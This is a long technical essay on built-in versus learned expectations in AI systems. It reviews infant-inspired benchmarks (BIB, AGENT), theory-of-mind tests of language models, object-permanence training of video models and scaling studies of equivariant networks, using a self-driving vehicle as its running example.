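
1. Each agent has its own preferences, in the form of a probability of choosing each object. Before any evidence comes in, all sets of preferences are equally likely.
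2. Each agent has an efficiency β, which can take five values from 0.2 to 0.8.
3. In each trial, the agent picks one object as its goal according to its preferences, after ruling out any it cannot reach.
4. The agent considers the cheapest route to its goal from each position. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2.
5. At each step, it chooses its move by the Boltzmann formula, so a higher β makes the cheapest move more likely.

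The model then infers the agent's goal and efficiency from its moves, a method called inverse planning. It calculates how probable those moves would be for every possible goal and every value of β, then uses Bayes' rule to convert the results into probabilities for the goal and the efficiency. The model is hierarchical because what it learns about an agent in one trial becomes its prior for that agent in the next.

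Many combinations of planner and reward fit any given behaviour, so the model can infer a goal only because its designers fixed most of the planner and the reward in advance. They assumed that the reward is always for reaching an object, that every step carries a known penalty, and that no agent tries to do badly. The model has to infer only which object the agent is trying to reach and the value of β.

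### One inference in numbers

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor one cell wide, with a blue object five steps to its left and a red one five steps to its right. In all eight familiarisation trials it went to the blue object. A flat prior over two objects works like one imaginary earlier visit to each, so the model now predicts

P(blue) = (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9

In the test trial, the agent steps right. If its goal is the red object, a step right leaves a total route of 5, and a step left makes it 7, because the agent would have to come back. The Boltzmann formula gives

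P(right | red) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β))

If the earlier trials have shown that the agent is efficient, with β = 0.8, the probability that it steps right is about 0.83 when it wants the red object and 0.17 when it wants the blue one. Each step to the right therefore multiplies the odds in favour of red by 0.83/0.17, or about 5.

| Steps to the right | Odds of red to blue | P(red) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
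| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 331 | 0.997 |

The model measures surprise partly by how much the probabilities of the goals change during the trial. Here P(blue) falls from 0.9 to 0.003, a change of about 0.9. If the agent had gone to the blue object, the change would have been 0.1. With the weights that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fitted, these changes give plausibility ratings of about 0.01 and 0.99. (These figures correct a reversed sign in their printed formula, so that surprising trials are rated less plausible.) The model multiplies this rating by two others, one for changes in efficiency and one for movements that no goal explains well.

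The same calculation works for the tasks that the networks failed. For a new agent, the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for each object, so the agent's walk to the red one changes the probabilities by only 0.5 and gets a rating of about 0.5. If the first agent had wandered so much that β = 0.2 fitted it best, each step to the right would multiply the odds by only 1.5. After five steps, the model would still give red a probability of just 0.45, because a wandering agent's steps are weaker evidence of its goal.

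### What the model does not have to find

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model a lot of information that an infant or a camera-based system has to work out. The model read the exact position and identity of every agent, object, key and barrier from the benchmark's data files. The team wrote the rules of the grid by hand, including that a key opens a lock. They also tuned the plausibility ratings, partly by hand and partly on 220 artificial episodes similar to the test ones. Some of these episodes had implausible endings, which BIB's own training set leaves out. Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare IRENE with the model because of those endings, although IRENE also reads the shapes' positions from the data files.

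The gap between 99.7 and about 48 per cent on preference reflects cleaner input and extra tuning as well as the assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a version that first converted three-dimensional scenes into symbols did about as well, which suggests that clean input was not essential in artificial scenes. But the assumptions match the benchmark closely. For instance, the step that rules out unreachable objects is almost a description of the inaccessible-goal task. The result shows that a short list of assumptions about agents is enough to solve BIB, but a network might still be able to learn those assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that such a model gets harder to write as surroundings and goals become more realistic.

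### AGENT: the same input for both sides

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from the same year, allows a fairer comparison. It contains 8,400 three-dimensional animations in which a cone, cube or sphere walks, climbs and jumps to reach objects. Two of its four scenarios cover preferences and efficiency, as in BIB. In the third, an agent jumps while a screen hides part of its path, and the screen then falls. A system that expects agents to move efficiently should predict an obstacle behind the screen. The fourth tests whether a system can infer how much an agent wants an object from the effort it makes to reach it. If an agent climbs a medium wall for one object but only a low wall for another, the system should expect it to choose the first when both are available.

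Shu and colleagues compared BIPaCK, a model with built-in expectations, with ToMnet-G, a neural network that learns from data. BIPaCK rebuilds each scene in a physics engine as cubes and spheres, proposes values for the agent's rewards and costs, plans a path and measures how far the agent strays from it. ToMnet-G summarises how an agent behaved in the familiarisation videos and predicts the agent's next path. In the main experiments, both models received the exact position, size and type of everything in the scene.

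| Training | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of trial | 90% | 96% |
| One type of trial held out | 65% | 94% |
| One whole scenario held out | 71% | 94% |

Individual people scored 91 per cent, so the network was about as accurate as a person on familiar kinds of trial. It did far worse than people when the test differed from its training. Its clearest failure came when Shu and colleagues left out of training the trials in which the surprising agent passes straight through a wall. The network then got only 5 per cent of these pairs right. It had learned that agents take short paths, and a path through a wall is very short. BIPaCK got all of these pairs right because its physics engine does not let agents pass through walls. BIPaCK made mistakes when its estimate of the effort of jumping was wrong and it predicted that an agent would walk round a low wall.

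The two models had the same input, so these results are better evidence than the BIB scores that built-in planning and physics help in unfamiliar situations. They also suggest that some apparent errors about agents are errors about objects. But the network was small and was trained on only 1,920 trials. Shu and colleagues say that training from scratch on their dataset will not work, and that a learner also needs either built-in biases or other data. They did not test a network first trained on a large amount of video. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to try IRENE on AGENT, but they could not reproduce AGENT's models from the published description and knew of no other paper that had used AGENT.

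### Stories about false beliefs

Language models may learn what to expect of people from text instead. Researchers first tested this with stories written for children. In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, then Anne moves the marble to a box. To predict where Sally will look, a child has to distinguish where Sally thinks the marble is from where it really is.

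Early successes with such stories turned out to be fragile. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 could solve a harder version, which asks what one character believes about another's belief, but sometimes failed when researchers reworded or altered it. In 2023 Tomer Ullman, who had also worked on AGENT, showed that small changes to the stories made GPT-3.5 fail. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a character who reads the label believes that the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, the model still answered that she believed it contained chocolate.

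Such errors suggest that GPT-3.5 had learned how the story usually goes rather than how beliefs depend on what people see. But the survey also describes a 2025 reply in which researchers removed many of the errors by adding a sentence stating what the change implied, for instance that people can see through the bag. On this reading, the models could often work out a character's belief once they knew what the character saw, but were weak at reasoning about the physical world.

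The delivery vehicle would pose the same danger under either explanation, but the repair would differ. A system may predict that people will step out when they have not noticed a car, yet fail to infer that a van blocks a child's view. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) argues that a system with a strong model of the world should in principle also have a theory of mind, since other minds are part of that world. The popcorn bag example fits this argument, but the BIB results count against assuming that a theory of mind follows automatically, because networks that predicted the shortest path almost perfectly still did not account for what each agent preferred.

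GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. Somewhat newer models have also shown weaknesses on harder tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes one such test, on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024, scored only slightly above chance.

### From stating a belief to acting on it

A correct answer about a belief is useful to a vehicle only if the belief changes what it predicts and does. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) divides test questions accordingly. Explicit questions ask what somebody believes, feels or intends. Applied questions ask what she will do as a result, what will follow, or whether an action was sensible. The gap is

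Δ = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

In a story about the child, an explicit question would be whether she knows that the vehicle is coming, and an applied question would be whether she will stop at the kerb. Suppose one model gets 95 per cent of the explicit questions right and 60 per cent of the applied ones, while another gets 55 per cent of each. The first model is better at both, even though it has a gap of 35 points and the second has none. The researchers therefore report the two accuracies along with the gap. An applied question can also be harder because it usually requires some knowledge of causes and ordinary life, as well as of minds.

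A system may predict another agent's behavior correctly without adapting to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A player who notices that her opponent always plays rock will predict rock and also start to play paper. GPT-4 failed to make a similar connection in a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players prefer different concerts but each would rather go to either one with the other than go alone. If they play repeatedly, taking turns is a fair solution. GPT-4 could state this solution when researchers asked for it, but did not take turns when it played.

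This result also comes from an old model, and its cause is unclear. GPT-4 may not have used its knowledge of the other player, or it may have aimed for the most points in each round. The second explanation would concern GPT-4's goal rather than its expectations of the other player.

Stories also make the task easier because the writer has already chosen the relevant facts, and changing the questions can't remove this advantage. A reader learns who is present, what she can see and why it matters from a sentence such as "the van blocked her view". A self-driving vehicle has to pick out the same facts from moving images, among hundreds of irrelevant details, before it can use anything it has learned from text. BIB and AGENT are closer to the vehicle's task because they require a system to predict an agent's behavior from its movements. A system that scores well on false-belief stories therefore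 still needs to be tested on observed people, and a system that fails BIB may still have knowledge it could express in words.

### What the vehicle needs to expect

At least three expectations about people directly affect safety: pedestrians have their own goals, may act inefficiently, and may not have seen the vehicle. Existing tests cover these expectations unevenly.

| Expectation | Closest test | What the test leaves out |
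|---|---|---|
| People pursue their own goals | Preference tasks in BIB and AGENT | Goals outside the picture, such as a friend's house |
| People may act inefficiently | BIB's inefficient agent | Consistent mistakes, such as underestimating a car's speed |
| People may not have seen you | False-belief stories | Working this out from an observed scene, and from the system's own position in it |

The inefficient agent in BIB always reaches its object but takes a longer path. Real mistakes are often more regular, like those of a pedestrian who always thinks cars are slower than they are. The Bayesian model can represent these mistakes only as a low β, which would make the pedestrian's next step look more random even though it is quite predictable.

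The third expectation is the least well tested. Gandhi and colleagues say that BIB does not test whether a system understands what agents perceive or believe, and its agents can always see the whole grid. AGENT also leaves out false beliefs. In both benchmarks, the system watches the scene from outside, so the agents cannot notice it or move out of its way. A self-driving vehicle is part of the scene it observes, and what a pedestrian does depends on whether she has noticed it.

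Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a child at the kerb steps out 2 per cent of the time if she has seen the vehicle and 30 per cent of the time if she has not. If the vehicle assumes an even chance that she has seen it, it should predict that she will step out with a probability of

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.16

If a van has been blocking the child's view, and there is only a 5 per cent chance that she has seen the vehicle, the risk rises to about 0.29. A system that assumes everybody has seen the vehicle would predict 0.02. It would underestimate the risk by a factor of 14 even if its model of the child's goals were perfect.

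Gandhi and colleagues suggest tests of perception and belief as a natural extension of BIB. A suitable pair of videos would show the same child walking to the same kerb as a vehicle approaches. In one video she would have a clear view of the vehicle, and in the other a van would block her view. Her path up to the kerb would be identical in both, so a network could not pass the test by extrapolating her movement. It would have to predict that she is more likely to keep walking when the van blocks her view.

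## Teaching an expectation through designed training

To tell whether the child at the kerb has seen the vehicle, a system must work out where she is looking. This is hard to learn from images because the visual cues are slight and ordinary footage has no labels for them. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) showed that a system can learn to do this from unlabelled video if one simple rule picks out the moments worth learning from.

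### From moving hands to gaze

The rule detects what the researchers call mover events, in which a moving part of the image touches a stationary part, which then moves or changes, according to an abstract of a talk by Ullman published by Technion, an Israeli university. A hand picking up a cup is a mover event, but a ball rolling past the cup is not. In videos of people handling things, the mover is usually a hand, so the program can learn what hands look like by collecting the movers.

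The program then uses the same events to learn where people are looking. At the start of each event, it finds the person's face with a ready-made detector and pairs the face image with the direction from the face to the point of contact. People usually look at what they are about to pick up, so a classifier trained on these pairs learns to estimate gaze direction from a face alone. The Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* reports that the classifier's accuracy on people it had not seen before approached that of adults under similar conditions. The test used 700 images of eight people, with each person left out of training in turn, according to slides from CBMM, a research centre at MIT.

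The rule doesn't refer to eyes or attention, so the designers specified very little. It resembles the crude detector that directs an infant's learning in Johnson and Morton's account of faces. It is also easy to inspect. An engineer can look through the events the program selected and draw the predicted gaze on a photograph next to human estimates, as the Weizmann Institute's *Seeing Like a Baby* does with arrows on the researchers' faces.

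Generalising to a new face is a fairly easy test, though, and reading the gaze of a child 20 metres away in the rain would be harder. According to the slides, the model mainly captures head direction, so it could miss a child who glances at the vehicle without turning their head. The rule also depends on people looking at what they touch, so the model would learn the wrong direction from footage of drivers changing gear, because they keep their eyes on the road.

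### Teaching V-JEPA 2 about containers

Xie and Alanwar tried to teach V-JEPA 2's predictor to expect a ball to remain inside a closed box, an expectation they had found missing. They left the architecture and encoder unchanged and trained only the predictor, on scenes a program generated during training. In some scenes a ball enters a box, and in others it misses the box or there is no ball. When the box later opens, the program hides its interior from then on, and the predictor has to predict what is inside.

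The training took 3,000 steps of 12 clips each, or about 43 hours of video, and ran in less than an hour on one graphics processor. Before training, the prediction for the opened box resembled a box with a ball in at most 17 per cent of scenes. After training, it did so in every scene, even when the ball had been out of sight for 2.9 seconds. In the control scenes, where the box should have been empty, the prediction resembled a box with a ball in at most 2 per cent of cases.

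The perfect score is less impressive because the same program drew the training and test scenes. The only test on unfamiliar material put the boxes in front of natural video, where the score was 97 per cent after half a second and 85 per cent after 2.9 seconds. The boxes and balls were still drawn, so these scores are weak evidence of how the model would handle real objects such as a child and a van.

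The new expectation was also hard to change. In another test, the researchers hid the strip along which a ball was rolling, then uncovered it for the last four frames to show that the ball had gone. V-JEPA 2 processes a clip as a whole, so it can use the end to revise what it infers about the middle. The container-trained predictor still placed the ball in the strip in 65 to 100 per cent of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds. That is not strictly a mistake, since the strip came back into view only after 3.2 seconds and the ball could have vanished in between. But for a predictor that the researchers had trained on ordinary video, the figure fell to 5 per cent by 0.8 seconds, compared with 63 per cent when the strip stayed hidden.

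That second predictor learned from 59,000 clips, mostly of people and robots handling things. In half of its training batches, the program hid part of the picture from some moment until the end of the clip. Without specific training on containers, the predictor continued to represent a hidden moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but it mostly placed the ball where it had last been visible. A vehicle that made the same error would predict that the child was still at the end of the van where she disappeared, when she may be about to step out at the other end.

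Xie and Alanwar also continued training the smallest V-JEPA 2 on natural video, using the kind of masking its developers had used. Afterward, it could keep track of a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but it still lost track of a stationary one. This is closer to learning from general data than to teaching by design. The researchers have not worked out which difference from the original training caused the improvement.

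### What raised the IntPhys score

The container training also raised the middle-sized model's score on IntPhys, the benchmark of possible and impossible videos, from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. To test whether learning about containers had improved the network's grasp of hidden objects in general, the researchers trained three more versions on similar scenes in which the inside of an opened box was never hidden. In one set of scenes objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in the third every object jumped to a random position in every frame.

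| Training | IntPhys, average surprise | IntPhys, minimum surprise | Moving ball kept after 1.07 s | Ball kept in closed box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% | 0–17% |
| Containers | 93.3% | 91.4% | not reported | 100% |
| Normal movement | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% | 0–30% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% | 0–30% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% | 0–30% |

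The two IntPhys columns cover the same videos but differ in how surprise was combined. For the second column, the researchers varied how many frames the network received and took the lowest surprise.

The last column shows that the container lessons taught something that none of the other versions learned. But they were not needed for the gain on IntPhys. Even the version with randomly jumping objects gained 4.5 points under the first rule, perhaps because training had adapted it to computer-drawn scenes. Under the second rule it did slightly better than the version in which nothing moved. So the benchmark does not show which expectation a network has learned, and its ranking of the networks depends on how the scores are calculated. On the harder IntPhys 2 there was no gain. The container-trained model scored between 51.2 and 54.2 per cent, and the released one between 52.8 and 54.0.

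The version trained on jumping objects kept a stationary hidden ball in at least 88 per cent of scenes, although no object in its training had ever stayed where it was. This raises a doubt about the probe, and Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that, on scenes from this program, it cannot distinguish a learned expectation of permanence from familiarity with the drawing style or a tendency to copy.

### A coin in a closed hand

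Real hands were harder, because V-JEPA 2's encoder mostly lost track of a coin once a hand closed over it. For training, the researchers pasted a coin onto the open palm in first-person video clips of a hand opening, closing and opening again.

At first they trained only the predictor, on clips in which a hand either closed over a coin and reopened with it still there, or never held one. In testing, the predictor predicted a coin in 75 per cent of the clips where there should have been one, and in none of the clips where there had never been one. But it also predicted a coin in every clip of a third kind, in which the coin was taken off the palm 0.8 seconds before the hand closed. It had learned that a hand that has held a coin will reveal a coin, which was always true in its training. A vehicle with the same shortcut would brake for a child behind any van she had walked past, even after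 she had left it.

The researchers removed the shortcut by adding the third kind of clip, mixing in the synthetic boxes and training the encoder as well. The table gives the percentage of clips in which the final models from two training runs expected a coin.

| Test clips | Coin in hand | Coin removed first | Never a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out clips from a training source | 100 | 0 | 0 |
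| Two people left out of training | 75–100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hands in magic tricks | 56 | 38–42 | 26 |

The first row is based on only eight hand closures and the second on four, and just five of those twelve had a version with the coin removed. The three cases are only partly separated on the magic tricks, which differ most from the training footage.

The training had a serious side effect. The two models scored 27.2 and 30.6 per cent on IntPhys, so their measured surprise was usually higher for the possible video than for the impossible one. Their expectation was also more persistent than the container-trained model's, and they placed a ball in the hidden strip in at least 80 per cent of scenes until the strip turned out to be empty. Tests on coins and hands alone would have made the training look successful.

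### One and a half million animations

A much larger project reduces the risk of shortcuts by training on many kinds of hidden-object scenes at once. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, wrote 150 small programs in the animation software Blender, 90 about object permanence and 60 about solidity. Their scenes include balls rolling through tunnels, cups changing places, a ball meeting a hole too small for it, and a shelf giving way. Each program produced 10,000 five-second clips with different colours, materials and lighting, and together the programs produced about 2,000 hours of video.

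The researchers used these clips to train Cosmos3-Nano, a video generator from the chip company Nvidia, without changing its architecture. The model receives a written prompt and roughly the first half of a clip, and must generate the second half, where the important event happens. Some programs have several possible outcomes, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising one. For example, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places, so the model has to keep track of which object is in which box. Animators made every movement by hand, without a physics engine, so the model learns physics as they understood it.

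Twenty people then compared pairs of videos from 14 models without knowing which model had made them. The trained model came third, behind two that regenerate the whole scene instead of continuing the clip. Its Elo rating was about 220 points higher than that of the next-best model that continues a clip, which means people should prefer its videos to that model's about 78 per cent of the time. It ranked first for objects covered by a moving screen but only eighth for collisions, although the ranking for each type of task is based on as few as five comparisons per model.

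These results do not show that the expectation transfers to unfamiliar scenes. The 300 test clips came from the same 150 programs as the training clips. The paper says in one place that each program varies the layout of its scenes, but in another that the random seed changes only colour, material and lighting, so some test scenes may closely resemble training scenes. The ranking did not include Cosmos3-Nano itself, so it does not show how much of the result is due to the training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in architecture.

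Researchers could answer much of this by ranking the original model and leaving a whole family of tasks out of training. If this training included no containers and the model could still follow a ball under a moving cup, it would have learned something more general than the tasks it trained on. Similar omissions revealed the limits of the network tested on AGENT.

A generated video makes the model's prediction easy to see, and a ball that comes out from under the wrong cup is an obvious mistake. But one video shows only one outcome, not the probabilities the model assigned to the others. A vehicle would need those probabilities when a child might come out at either end of a van.

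### Biases from descriptions and programs

Writing 150 lessons still requires someone to decide what to teach. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tried to take the biases from people instead. They worked with boards of 16 squares, each red or white. To find out which patterns people expect, they covered one square, told a person that a very simple rule had produced the board, and asked for the covered square's colour. The next person received the completed board with another square covered. After many rounds, the boards drifted towards patterns that people find natural, such as lines and U shapes.

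They also needed boards with similar statistics that did not come from people. To make them, they trained a small network on the human boards to predict a covered square, then repeated the procedure using the network's predictions instead of people's guesses.

An artificial agent then played a game in which it uncovered squares to find all the red ones while avoiding the white ones. People did better on the human boards. The agent did better on the network's boards, even though it had trained only on human ones. To change this, the researchers gave the agent a second task during training:

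total loss = loss on the game + c × error in predicting a description of the board

Here c sets the weight of the second task. The description is a list of numbers that summarises a sentence or a short drawing program, and the researchers tried several kinds.

| Second task: predict a summary of | Boards on which the agent did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Network's boards |
| People's descriptions | Human boards |
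| A list of the red squares' coordinates | Network's boards |
| Drawing programs with reusable parts | Human boards |
| Drawing programs without reusable parts | No significant difference |
| The board itself | No significant difference |

The reusable parts came from DreamCoder, a system that looks for short programs and turns recurring pieces into new commands. One of these commands drew a U shape, which people also had a phrase for. The coordinates already describe the board completely, so people's descriptions added no information about it. Kumar and colleagues attribute the benefit to abstract concepts such as "line" and "U shape".

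The agent trained on people's descriptions did worse on the network's boards than it had without them. We should expect this from a real bias, since a bias borrowed from people helps where the world matches their expectations and does harm elsewhere. For the delivery vehicle, a similar method would have a network predict a person's description of each clip, such as "she can't see the car because of the van", while it learns to predict her path. It is easy to check the descriptions but harder to check what the network learns from them. Kumar and colleagues could measure what their agent had learned only through its play. They also point out that collecting enough descriptions becomes very expensive outside a small world like theirs.

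### A prior or a good starting point?

If designers can write the bias down as a probability model, they can generate the lessons from it. R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023). Their subject was formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The method works like this:

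1. A Bayesian model assigns a probability to every possible rule, with higher probabilities for rules built from fewer parts.
2. The program draws a rule from this model and generates strings that follow it.
3. A copy of a neural network trains on some of the strings and takes a test on others.
4. The program adjusts the original network's starting weights so that a copy would do better on the test.
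5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new rules, 25,000 times in all.

This training gives the network starting weights that let it learn a new language from few examples. On 56 test languages, the network did about as well as a Bayesian learner with the prior written in explicitly.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a good starting point, not a prior. A prior works like a penalty that stays in force throughout learning. McCoy and Griffiths' network starts from better weights, but after that it only reduces its error on the training strings. The dispute is partly about words, since stopping early also keeps a network close to its starting weights. But the distinction matters when training continues for longer. McCoy and Griffiths trained on each new language for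 only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued to about 55 passes, the network's error on new strings rose, most clearly for languages with a large variety of strings.

They also tested whether the network had learned to count. Using a language whose strings are a's followed by equally many b's, they checked whether it predicted the end of the string at the right moment.

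| Training strings | Most a's in a training string | Most a's handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

Well and colleagues emphasise that the network fails on longer strings, whereas the Bayesian learner found the rule from 1,000 examples and can apply it to any length. The original evaluation did not reveal this because it covered only the 25 most common strings, which are short. But the first row shows that the starting weights contained a lot of useful bias, because after ten examples with no more than four a's, the network handled strings with 51. What it had learned works well beyond its data but is not the rule, and the network still had not learned the rule after 10,000 times as many examples.

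The Bayesian model is also easier to check, because an engineer can read its list of parts and probabilities. The network's weights can't be read this way, and Well and colleagues see no reason to assume that whatever bias the weights contain matches the original model.

The same problem could affect a vehicle that first learns about hidden children in simulation and then trains on its fleet's footage. If the simulation only sets the starting weights, months of footage from quiet streets could gradually erase the expectation. Xie and Alanwar did not report whether their container expectation survives further training on ordinary video. Mixing simulated scenes into all later training would be safer, because training would keep penalizing the network whenever it forgot a hidden child.

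### Learning biases from what people do

Mineault and colleagues' *NeuroAI for AI Safety* roadmap proposes, more broadly, using human behaviour to specify the biases. Kumar and colleagues' boards are a small example of how this might work, because people's guesses were enough and nobody had to define what makes a pattern natural.

Drivers' behaviour is harder to interpret, because of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A network trained to copy drivers who pass parked vans without slowing would learn not to slow, whether those drivers expected no child to appear or accepted the risk that one would. The guessing game avoided this problem by asking people only what they expected, with nothing to gain or lose from the answer.

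The proposal also leaves open how well such biases would work in situations that people rarely meet. Drivers seldom encounter a child behind a van, so their habits there may be as poor a guide as the fleet's footage. Engineers would also have to use matched pairs of videos to find the learned biases, because they would have no list of them to read.

Researchers could collect people's expectations separately from driving. They could stop a recorded drive just before each parked van, ask people how likely it is that somebody will step out, and train the network to predict their answers. They could also compare the answers with what happened next and leave out the ones that proved wrong.

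## Comparing built-in and learned structure as data and compute grow

Writing lessons for a network and coding expectations into it both take time. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton gives a reason to doubt that this work is worthwhile. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, but researchers usually plan as if it were fixed, which leaves adding human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. In slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and general methods that can use it overtake those that rely on researchers' knowledge.

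### Sutton's four cases

The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search through possible moves, whereas most researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and simple solid shapes.

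Sutton finds the same pattern in all four cases. Built-in knowledge helps at first, then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from more search and learning. He therefore would not build knowledge of objects, other agents, space or symmetries into a system.

Sutton's cases show that general methods can overtake built-in knowledge as compute grows, but they are weak evidence that this will always happen. He chose fields in which general methods had already won, and the winning systems differed from the losing ones in many ways besides how much knowledge was built in. A chess program can also lose a million practice games without hurting anyone, while a vehicle that learns by making mistakes on the road could injure people. Sutton himself says that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, which is the period that matters to a company putting vehicles on the street next year.

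His vision example also fits awkwardly with his conclusion. He says that modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, but convolution is a built-in symmetry. Vision transformers have since removed most of it, so the example may yet support his conclusion.

### What DeepMind built into AlphaZero

Marcus had examined the Go case a year before Sutton's essay. The AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero in 2017 as a system that had mastered Go "without human knowledge", starting from a blank slate. A successor, AlphaZero, used much the same method for Go, chess and shogi. Marcus lists what the designers had supplied:

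- the rules of the game and the structure of the board
- Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by exploring a sample of the continuations that could follow it
- convolutional layers, which suit Go because many patterns of stones mean much the same anywhere on the board
- in AlphaGo Zero, a procedure that used the rotations and reflections of the Go board, which the designers left out for chess because a chess position changes its meaning when rotated

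DeepMind's earlier Atari system had neither of the first two and made no game-specific use of symmetry. Marcus infers that AlphaGo Zero played so well partly because of its extra structure. He suspects, without evidence, that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and did not report that it failed. Nobody removed the items one at a time to measure what each contributed. Marcus admits that his positive case is the weaker half of his argument, because nobody has systematically searched for built-in knowledge that helps across many kinds of problems.

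Both men can cite AlphaZero as support because they classify tree search differently. Marcus considers it innate because programmers built it in, while Sutton considers it one of the two general methods that designers should build in. AlphaZero was also given the rules of Go, which are more clearly specific knowledge. DeepMind's later system MuZero learned its own model of each game to plan with, but it kept the tree search. This supports Sutton on the rules but does not refute Marcus's point about search.

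Marcus calls DeepMind's approach reductive, meaning that researchers start with a system that works and remove as much built-in structure as they can. He argues that less built-in structure is not automatically better, and gives the example of a young ibex on a cliff, which cannot safely learn about falling from experience. He also warns that machinery that is enough for board games may not be enough elsewhere. In Go, both players see the whole board and the rules are exact, whereas on a street some pedestrians are hidden and nobody can write down exact rules for what a child will do next.

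### What a symmetry should save

Past AI systems differed in more than their built-in structure, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of that structure by comparing them. For symmetries, researchers can isolate the effect by training two similar networks, one with the symmetry built in and one without, and increasing the data or computing power for both.

Suppose a network has to decide from an overhead picture which of two cars must give way at a crossroads, in a country where drivers give way to the right. Rotating the picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees does not change the answer. These three rotations, together with leaving the picture unchanged, form a group of four transformations. If there are 4,000 possible pictures and none looks the same after a rotation, they fall into 1,000 sets of four. A learner that has to memorise every picture needs 4,000 examples, but one that treats all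 four versions as the same picture needs only 1,000. Theory predicts this kind of reduction, by a factor of about the size of the group.

A car coming from the right in a picture comes from the left in its mirror image, so the correct answer changes. If a designer added mirror images to the group, doubling it to eight in the hope of a further saving, the network would have to give the same answer to both pictures.

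Adly measured the reduction in training examples on a deliberately simple task. Points lie in a ring divided into alternating sectors, and the network classifies each point by its kind of sector. The pattern repeats n times around the ring, so n rotations leave it unchanged. The model with built-in symmetry runs the same small network on all n rotated copies of a point and averages the results. With 12 rotations, it reached 80 per cent accuracy with 400 training examples, while an ordinary network needed 6,400, which is 16 times as many, compared with a predicted 12 times.

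The agreement is less precise than it looks. Adly tried only training sets that doubled in size each time, so the measured factor could only be a power of two. If the saving grew in proportion to the group's size, a line fitted to the results on logarithmic scales would have a slope of 1. The estimated slope was 1.28, but the more cautious of two confidence intervals runs from −0.63 to 1.72, which is consistent with no saving at all. A test with more closely spaced training sizes was inconclusive. The best-supported result is that a misaligned symmetry does worse than the correct one. The evidence that it also does worse than no symmetry is weaker.

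The study also compared models with a built-in symmetry to models trained using data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of examples to the training data. The table shows how many examples each version needed in a repeat of the experiment.

| Rotations | Symmetry built in | Augmented, one view at test time | Augmented, all views averaged at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 3,200 | 50 |
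| 6 | 100 | Not reached | 100 |
| 8 | 800 | Not reached | 800 |
| 12 | 1,600 | Not reached | 1,600 |

The results in the last column are identical to the built-in model's because both come from the same computation, which averages a network's output over all the rotations, both in training and in use. The built-in model's advantage disappears only because the designer has imposed this averaging as a rule at run time, which is another way of building in the symmetry.

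The middle column is also poor evidence against ordinary augmentation, which usually scores each rotated copy separately. In training, Adly scored the average over the copies, so the network was never trained to get any single copy right, but Adly then tested it on single copies.

Even when built-in structure reduces the data a model needs, it may not reduce the computation. A model that processes 12 copies of every example does 12 times as much computation on each, so if it needs a twelfth of the examples, the total stays about the same.

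### Colliding objects

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) used a harder task and much larger networks. A simulator produced 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. The network receives the objects' shapes and positions at two moments and predicts their positions at the next. Rotating, shifting or mirroring the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the correct prediction in the same way. The team compared a standard transformer with one that has this symmetry built in.

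They varied the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations in training, from 10^16 to 10^19. For each network they fitted a formula for the average squared error L in terms of the number of adjustable parameters N and the amount of training data D:

standard: L = 1.27/N^0.909 + 0.202/D^0.379

built-in: L = 0.000282/N^0.348 + 469/D^0.734

The exponents show how quickly each part of the error shrinks. The built-in network gains more from extra training data, and the standard one gains more from extra parameters. If the designer divides a compute budget C between size and training in the best way, the formulas become

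standard: L = 1.03/C^0.268

built-in: L = 0.14/C^0.236

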